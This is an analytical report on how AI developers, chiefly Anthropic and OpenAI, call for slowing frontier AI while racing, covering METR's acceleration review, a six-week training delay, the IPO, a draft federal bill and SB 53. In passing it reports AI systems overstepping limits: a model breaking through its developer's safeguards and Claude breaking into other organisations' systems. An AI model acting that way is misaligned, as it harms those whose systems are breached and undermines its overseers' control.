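3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

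Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the essay by itself did not postpone anything.

Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, posted "Dario is right". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis leads, also supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. A developer risks little by endorsing a slowdown that begins only when everyone joins, and may even gain if a competitor takes the idea more seriously than it does. Altman's promise was more informative than general agreement because outsiders can later check whether OpenAI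 admitted any evaluators and what it let them see.

The evaluators are supposed to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for an authority that can penalise the bank, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave.

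In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them. thezvi complains that their access falls short of an employee's. If so, they may not learn of a training run until the company chooses to tell them.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR was already conducting an outside review at Anthropic when Amodei wrote his first essay. Its small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time researchers, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The review was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had arranged it earlier in the year.

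METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

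| Basis of the estimate | Current pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

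METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If research had become 12 times as fast, the models would presumably have improved much more than twice as quickly. Either people overestimate their gains or the work that AI speeds up is only part of what makes a model better.

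METR's work is worth taking seriously because it accepted no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, and has criticised the company in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had also not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

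The published report is still a limited check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of relevant information from METR itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

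Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is fair for someone who wants the whole industry to slow down. But readers can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's business, because keeping the same details secret would do both.

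METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public account had been more reassuring than its private one. In its August public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

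The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic did say in the public report that it had become less confident, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. METR nevertheless found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

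In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have been misled about something more serious than a small numerical error, since outsiders are supposed to be able to use thresholds to judge when to start worrying.

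In September, Amodei wrote that developers must slow down, which looks awkward given METR's finding that his own company, Anthropic, was moving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, so its summer pause can't have stopped all its major work.

Amodei has a reasonable defence, because he gave this acceleration as his first reason for the appeal and had never claimed that Anthropic was already slowing. METR's findings support his description of the problem, but they also show that the appeal had not visibly slowed Anthropic by the end of October.

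### What Anthropic postponed in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. Amodei stressed that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of the company's priorities than its summer pause, which it began after its own models caused trouble.

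| Step | What Anthropic gives up | What continues | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining moves to January | At least six weeks on its next model | Sales, and research on a smaller scale | Staff, and evaluators with access to records of computing use |
| New frontier models wait 14 days before helping to improve later ones | Two weeks of faster research per model | Research with older models | Evaluators who can see how staff use the new model |
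| More than 100 extra staff move to safety work | Their work on capabilities and products | Work by the rest of the company | The staff themselves, and evaluators |

Six weeks is a considerable loss against close competitors. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's remark that only a few months often separate the leading American developers. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. The time society gains is more modest. If Anthropic advances at twice its earlier pace and the delay stops all progress for six weeks, it would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace in the remaining 46 weeks of a year, compared with 104 weeks' worth without the delay. Its average pace over the year would be about 1.8 times the old one.

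Even that example overstates the slowdown because, as UA.News reports in *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic is continuing research and development on a smaller scale. Chips reserved for pretraining might also serve customers or improve existing models in the meantime, which would offset some of the loss. However, Anthropic says it may extend the delay if the safety work hasn't produced proper results by January. It has also postponed some product launches and the full internal use of an advanced model to allow more testing and better monitoring.

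Outsiders would find it hard to check what Anthropic gave up, because they never saw the original schedule. Anthropic's staff know whether pretraining was due to begin in November, but customers can't tell whether the project was already running late. It is easier to check whether Anthropic keeps to the delay, because an evaluator who can see how it uses its chips could confirm that no large run began before January.

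An evaluator would also have to be free to publish that finding. Under the terms of METR's autumn review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, which would normally include the start date of a training run. METR could share its broad conclusions, so it might have been able to report a broken promise, but readers would have had to trust METR without seeing the evidence. If embedded evaluators work under similar terms, the companies should at least agree in advance that evaluators may say whether a public promise was kept.

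The 14-day wait delays research much less. It applies before Anthropic uses any new model that "advances the frontier" in research meant to improve its successors. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose about a day and a half of work if the new one would make them a tenth faster, and two weeks' worth if it would make them twice as fast. Anthropic calls the measure experimental, and Amodei presents it as a first step towards a speed limit. He wants the law to require a pause of 60 to 90 days.

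The wait will be hard to enforce without close access to the company. Research to improve a model and research to make it safer often use the same tools, so a team could describe much of its work either way. An evaluator might therefore need to know what employees asked the new model to do, as well as which model they used. The wait could be useful even if it slows research very little, because it gives Anthropic a fixed period to find faults in a new model before that model influences the next one.

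Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Such experts are scarce, so the move is probably a bigger sacrifice than it looks from the headcount. However, part of their work is to stop people stealing Anthropic's models and research secrets. This protects the public, but the company would want to do it anyway.

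Anthropic reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can learn little from that total without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei says the number is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

### Limits that would bind several developers

Amodei's second essay outlined a law based on five principles, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. Developers would have to assess a new model's alignment and security risks before training it or using it internally. A government agency or licensed outside body would carry out mandatory tests. Regulators could then block a release or internal training if they considered the risk unacceptable.

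Amodei said Anthropic's own steps demonstrated its belief in these principles. They demonstrate the speed limits only on a small scale and are little evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a regulator that told it to stop. A company can sincerely want a law that binds everyone yet do much less alone, because acting alone would not slow its competitors. But a company could also favor such a law while expecting it never to pass. The voluntary steps help distinguish these two cases only to the extent that the company sacrifices something by taking them.

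On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed capability thresholds that several developers would share. A shared threshold has an advantage over a delay by one company because no developer would fear being overtaken by a competitor that reached the same threshold and carried on. But developers would have to agree on how to measure capabilities. Even with extensive access to a single company, METR estimated that company's rate of progress at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. A developer near a threshold would have a strong reason to prefer whichever method put it below that threshold.

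Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their essay a few hours after Amodei's. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They wrote that AI development must preserve "humanity's control over its own future". Evolving limits could become stricter as evidence of danger grows, or looser whenever a developer is about to exceed them. Until developers agree on who sets the limits and how, OpenAI gives up very little by supporting them.

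OpenAI's actions are better evidence of its intentions than this essay. Delaying training in September was a real sacrifice, though OpenAI did so only after its own model had broken through its safeguards. By its own account, Anthropic had no such trigger for its November delay, but the delay came less than four weeks after a METR report made the company's acceleration public. The report may have put pressure on Anthropic, but McCandlish promised new safety measures the day it appeared, so the company was probably already planning some of them.

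### Whether the developers really mean to slow down

Critics can point out that the developers kept releasing more powerful models while warning about the pace. Anthropic is most open to this criticism because its appeal and its release in June came four days apart. A release can be consistent with an appeal to slow training, since the developer may have finished the model months earlier. But a release also brings in revenue that can pay for the next model, and it gives competitors something to catch up with. A developer that wanted the whole industry to slow down would have to consider both effects.

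Rivals also did not stop. thezvi argues that a company trying to lead in both safety and capability encourages others to race in both, and that the safety gains don't justify the capability race if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. Amodei partly agrees, writing that setting a good example works better from the front but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He argues that a careful company near the front can still reduce the total risk by raising standards elsewhere, but that depends on how much rivals copy it. Anthropic can point to OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, but no rival is known to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay.

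Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely. thezvi replies that Amodei never explains how he would discover that he was wrong, and asks whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. This is a good question because it separates his fear of authoritarian states, which would no longer apply to such a pause, from his other two reasons, which still would.

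A promise to stop if safety proves impossible is also hard to test. In METR's review, researchers with unusual access could not agree on a precise rate of progress, let alone on whether a future model would be safe. Anthropic would probably come gradually to the conclusion that safety was impossible, while its own staff disagreed and a competitor was releasing something new. Outsiders would learn more from a published account of what evidence would change Amodei's mind than from another assurance.

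The companies partly accept that people have reason to distrust them. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants audits, evaluators and liability alongside voluntary measures. thezvi agrees but worries that audits will lack any power to stop a company. A developer can only partly meet that objection by itself. It can let evaluators publish unfavorable findings and promise to wait for their approval, but it can also withdraw the promise. Distrust also makes it easier to dismiss a developer's appeal for regulation as a tactic, even when the regulation would be a good idea.

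### Why the shares rose on 30 November

Anthropic's shares ended 30 November at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent from the previous close. The rise is not good evidence that investors rewarded the delay. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automatically written report, lists the delay as bad news for the shares and gives two other reasons for the rise. An analyst expected Anthropic's annualised revenue to approach $89.1 billion by December, and the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes, so funds that track those indexes would have to buy them. The investment bank Baird also began covering Anthropic that day with a favourable rating and a price target of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

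The shares had been recovering before the announcement. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* describes a six-session rally to a record on 3 December, after a low of $73.85 on 25 November. finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 27* (2026) reports that the shares rose 11 per cent that day, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.3 per cent. By midday on 30 November, Anthropic was up 10.5 per cent and the Nasdaq 1.2 per cent. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed Anthropic's rise to a continuing rebound in AI shares.

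If Anthropic's shares had moved with the Nasdaq in the same proportion as on 27 November, they would have been up about 5.7 per cent by midday on the 30th. They rose nearly 5 percentage points more than that. One earlier day is a very rough guide, and the revenue forecast, the MSCI decision, the Baird rating and the essay could all have contributed to the difference. The delay might have lowered the price a little while the other news raised it. The evidence shows only that any harm from the delay was too small to outweigh everything else.

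If investors did reward the announcement, Anthropic would have gained by making it. But carrying out the delay still means losing weeks of training, whether Anthropic's shares rise or fall.

Suppose announcing a delay raises a developer's value by 10, and getting caught breaking the promise lowers it by 20. Actually delaying lowers a careful developer's value by 4, because it can put the time to good use, and a careless developer's by 12. If outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of discovering a breach, either developer can expect to gain 10 − 6 = 4 by announcing a delay and secretly carrying on. The careless developer does this, because it would lose 2 by delaying, but the careful one gains 6 by keeping its word, so it delays. Outsiders see the same announcement from both. If the chance of discovery rises to 60 per cent, the careless developer would expect to lose 2 whether it cheated or delayed,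 so it makes no announcement. Only the careful developer still announces a delay, so outsiders can now tell the two apart, even though the reward for announcing is still 10.

If the chance of discovery falls to 10 per cent, even the careful developer does better by cheating, since it would gain 8 by cheating and 6 by delaying. The embedded evaluators matter more to this signal than the investors, because a rise in the share price can make a promise more attractive, but someone has to check that the company keeps it.

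Investors rewarded the announcement within a day, while Anthropic had to wait at least another month before it could begin pretraining. About 303 million employee shares become eligible for sale from 15 December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%*. Some employees who gained from the announcement could therefore sell before outsiders learned whether the company had kept to the delay. This does not suggest that they planned to, and a stock-market fall in early December could have erased the gain.

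The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement also can't show what Amodei expected when he made the decision. The shares had fallen below their issue price less than a week earlier, so he had reason to fear that news of a late model would push them down again. If he did fear this, announcing the delay was braver than it looks in hindsight. The next developer to consider announcing a delay will have seen Anthropic's shares rise, so its announcement will be weaker evidence of restraint unless an outsider can confirm the delay.

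## Lobbying and share sales set beside public warnings

Before Anthropic could sell shares, it had to publish a prospectus telling investors how it planned to make money and what might go wrong. It filed the document on 26 October 2026, ten days after Politico reported that the company was circulating a draft AI law in Congress. Both texts help in judging Anthropic's public warnings because the company has to commit itself in them to what it plans and wants, while Amodei can use an essay to describe what the whole industry ought to do.

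### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave investors much the same warnings it gave the public. Of the prospectus's 335 pages, 93 covered risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. Investors can sue if a company leaves out a known danger, so even a developer that was careless about safety would have listed these on its lawyers' advice.

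Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Rai's *Anthropic IPO* puts the company's total computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, about eleven times its annualised revenue in October.

These contracts work against a safety pledge by making it more expensive for Anthropic to pause training. From December, it expects to owe SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $4.3 billion over six weeks, presumably whether or not it is training a new model. It could use the chips to serve customers during a pause, but a company that seriously expected to stop training for a year or two would be unwise to sign such contracts.

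The prospectus and Amodei's essays differ most on recursive self-improvement. In September he wrote that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", as quoted in International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI*. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement its core business plan in the prospectus, calling it "closing the loop", and claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Apart from admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic also told investors that pacing must happen across the industry.

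The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants a law to restrain everyone and expects to race until there is one. But "if at all" suggested that the company might decide against self-improving AI, which a reader of the prospectus would not expect. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November matters more than its length suggests, because it delays work that the company had just told investors was decisive.

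New shareholders can't easily change this plan. The founders hold a special class of shares that lets them largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This protects costly safety decisions from impatient investors, but it also means neither investors nor the Trust can hold the founders to those decisions.

### Senator Warren's question

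Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei on 27 October about Anthropic, which had disclosed a risk of catastrophe while preparing to sell shares. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding* quotes her argument that money from the sale would speed up the technology during an intense debate about its dangers. She reminded Amodei of his warning that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom".

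Warren also worried about retirement savers. According to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026), index providers had dropped their waiting periods for newly listed companies, so retirement funds that track an index would have to buy Anthropic's shares even if they were overpriced. She asked ten questions and wanted answers by 3 November. On 18 November she said that Anthropic "fails to answer for" the threat to retirement savings, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat to 'Entire Financial*.

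The warnings did not visibly put investors off. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, even though it raised the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. The sale raised about $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. With demand this strong, Anthropic probably lost little by being frank about the dangers.

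In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world realise AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. If a careful company has to be at the frontier to raise the industry's standards, as Amodei believes, it needs money for chips, and selling shares is one way to get it. This argument is a coherent answer to Warren, but it would justify raising almost any amount. Anthropic would also have to explain at what point the harm from more capital speeding up the race outweighs the benefit of keeping a careful company near the front.

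Personal greed is a weaker explanation here than it would be for most founders. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders plan to donate 80 per cent of their equity, a portion worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that Anthropic is putting 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The founders sold shares worth about $2 billion in the offering, or about 1.4 per cent of the total holding that the pledge implies. But most of the donation is still only a promise, and people who intend to give their shares away also want a high price.

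### The bill that Anthropic drafted

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft bill. Under the bill, developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. Evaluators registered with the department would assess them periodically and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that developers could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

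The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt the model.

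The federal bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. One reader quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* concluded that it would replace almost all of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier AI safety. States would keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and their common law on liability.

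Nathan Calvin thought the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. It appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, while making the federal power to do so very hard to use. The head of the agency would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. If a model seemed likely to escape control within a year, it might therefore be too dangerous to keep training, but a judge might be unable to stop it because the danger was not imminent enough.

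Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, is less critical in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers have offered. But he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, and warns that evaluators who need no government licence might compete to be lenient.

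Bullock also suggested a respectable reason for limiting the shutdown power, which is that a president could abuse it against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, because the Pentagon had excluded it in February and the federal government had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. This explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved, but not why California should lose its powers, since the federal government had punished the company.

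The October draft also fell short of Anthropic's own conditions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, opposed overriding state law without a federal law at least as strong as the framework it proposed. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, judged the draft weaker than that framework.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation. His statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, promised changes that would give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to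 shut down a model. Cimino is right that a bill needs votes, but Anthropic made its concessions in its opening offer, a month after Amodei publicly warned that the danger was urgent.

Amodei's essay of 30 November is much closer to the critics' position. He wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

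| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress overrides those on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may go further "in most areas" |
| Power to block a model | A judge may order it in the face of imminent danger | Government may stop a release or a training run, under a defined process |
| Outside testers | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies, or testers they license |
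| Liability | State common law survives | Complying with the law is no defence |

Between the two, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which made a broad override harder to pass (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The critics may have persuaded Anthropic, or it may have stopped asking for something it could no longer get. Two facts slightly favour the first explanation. Cimino had promised before the election to narrow the override, and Anthropic had angered White House staff by lobbying against a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). A revised bill would be better evidence than the essay, because the essay's "most areas" might still exclude the ones in dispute.

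### The lists that Calvin and Amodei exchanged

The leak led Calvin to ask what Anthropic really was, and he listed nine things that made him doubt the company. Amodei answered with decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and far outweighed Calvin's list. thezvi reprints the exchange. Each side chose its own examples, so counting them proves little. A better test is whether a developer that cared only about profit would have made the same decisions.

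| Decision | Cited by | Would a developer that cared only about profit have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Amodei | Probably not |
| Filters that block legitimate biology | Amodei | Probably not this strictly |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Amodei | Unlikely, although it pleases some in Washington |
| Holding back Mythos | Amodei | Possibly, for the publicity or for lack of chips |
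| Backing limits on chip exports to China | Amodei | Possibly, because they hold back Chinese rivals |
| Deals for computing power, a chip team, AI-led research | Calvin | Yes, but so would a careful developer trying to stay in front |
| Dropping the promise to pause alone | Calvin | Yes, but a careful one might too |
| Playing down hacking incidents to Congress | Calvin | Yes, and a careful one would have had less reason to |
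| Overriding state laws in the draft bill | Calvin | Yes, and a careful one would have asked for more in return |

Amodei described the spending on chips and AI-led research as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. His strategy requires a company at the frontier, so he is right that these activities don't show bad faith, but they can't show good faith either.

The letter to Congress is harder to explain. After Claude broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". This is much milder than Amodei's public warning about swarms of badly aligned agents. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. Its staff may have believed the explanation when they wrote it, but the mistake favoured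 Anthropic, and they made it in a letter to lawmakers who could regulate the company.

Both lists mention the government's power to block models. Amodei cites his June essay, in which he argued for that power when few politicians would consider it, and says people attacked Anthropic intensely for it. Calvin cites the draft bill that would have made the power very hard to use. The bill deserves more weight because legislators could have enacted it as written.

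Amodei has the better evidence that Anthropic will turn away particular customers and uses, but Calvin has the better case that the company was reluctant, at least until November, to let anyone else stop it from developing a model. A company that sincerely believed it was more careful than any regulator could behave this way.

### OpenAI's record with legislators

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked US senators to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. A month later, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not dangerous in itself, though some uses of it might be. A careful developer could have believed this about a model as weak as GPT-3, so the lobbying is only modest evidence against Altman's sincerity.

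In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

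A company's preference for federal over state AI law is more convincing when the company proposes a strong federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2026 federal proposal specified pre-emption of state law far more fully than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess developers. If Congress enacted pre-emption first, state rules could disappear before their federal replacement worked.

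In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes experts' suspicions that both companies wanted public favour and a say in their own rules before selling shares. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's recent pause in training, which is a better reply than another statement would have been. But the essay that Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November named no government role or means of enforcement, as Parekh notes, while Amodei at least asked for an agency that could stop his own company.

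OpenAI's support for state bills also seems inconsistent with its president's donations. The company expressed support for New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. By then Brockman was a major backer of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and had chosen Bores, the act's sponsor, as its first target. Brockman and his wife had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group supporting President Trump. These were personal gifts, and Brockman may have had reasons unrelated to AI. Even so, legislators learn more from donations of this size than from a statement of support for a bill that is about to become law. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favours regulation.

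Altman has said that OpenAI will delay its own share sale until 2027, and gave safety as the reason. If the delay slowed OpenAI down, it would answer Warren's objection better than Anthropic did. But a company that can still raise money privately may lose little by waiting, and volatile markets would be another reason to wait.

Meta's lobbying is easier to reconcile with its public position. It has warned less about catastrophe than Anthropic or OpenAI, refused in 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and set up political groups to support candidates friendly to the industry. An audience can infer little from this consistency about how careful Meta is.

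### Whether safety warnings keep competitors out

Some critics think leading developers warn of danger to get rules that hurt their rivals. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, accuses Anthropic of backing chip restrictions and casting suspicion on open-weight models because both protect its closed, expensive models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the milder point that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If these critics are right, we would expect developers to favour rules that burden others more than themselves, and to warn loudest when competitors are catching up.

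A rule can favour large companies by imposing fixed costs. If tests and audits cost $30 million a year, they would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a startup earning $300 million and less than 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's. But Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer only if its models were very large and either its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The startup would therefore normally pay nothing. Developers just above the revenue threshold would have the most reason to complain, because the same costs would take about 6 per cent of their revenue. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, also aims to spare smaller companies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

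Some of Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic more than its rivals. One would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. The developer whose models help most would lose the most from this wait, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's help a great deal. Amodei also prefers limits on dangerous capabilities to limits on computing power. A limit on computing power could preserve a leader's advantage by stopping others from outspending it, whereas a capability threshold stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Someone who wanted to protect Anthropic's lead would probably have proposed different rules.

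The October draft doesn't fit the theory well either. Overriding state laws and restricting the power to block models would have eased regulation of every large developer, including OpenAI. This looks like ordinary lobbying against regulation. Wilcox accuses Anthropic of wanting rules heavy enough to crush its rivals, while Calvin accuses it of nearly the opposite, wanting rules too light to restrain it.

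The theory fits the evidence on China better. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten export restrictions. Such restrictions would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both warning Washington about Chinese open-weight models in July, according to an Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, calls the timing of the appeals to slow down "very suspicious", though she thinks the companies are worried about safety as well as sales.

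The timing fits the safety explanation equally well, because the attack on Hugging Face and several other incidents happened in the same months. Open-weight models also raise a real safety concern, since anyone can remove their refusals after downloading them. Amodei says supporting export controls has caused trouble with partners Anthropic depends on, and Anthropic has given up sales by refusing Chinese-controlled customers. A warning can be true even if the developer has a commercial motive for giving it, so evidence of the motive doesn't settle whether legislators should act on the warning.

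Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute worries that governments will let the leading companies form a "safety cartel", and recommends competition rules and interoperability requirements that make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. A developer could answer much of the suspicion that it is using safety to keep rivals out by supporting those measures along with safety laws. The competition measures would not slow a dangerous model, but a company trying to keep rivals out would not want them, because they would make it easier for rivals to take its customers.

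## California's SB 53 and legal liability for safety statements

A developer that broke its own safety framework used to risk little beyond its reputation. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Developers still write these frameworks themselves, but since the law took effect in January 2026, the state can fine them for not following them.

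### What SB 53 requires

Most of SB 53's duties fall on a "large frontier developer", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies with less revenue that train models on this scale have some of the duties, but the law sets fines only for large frontier developers.

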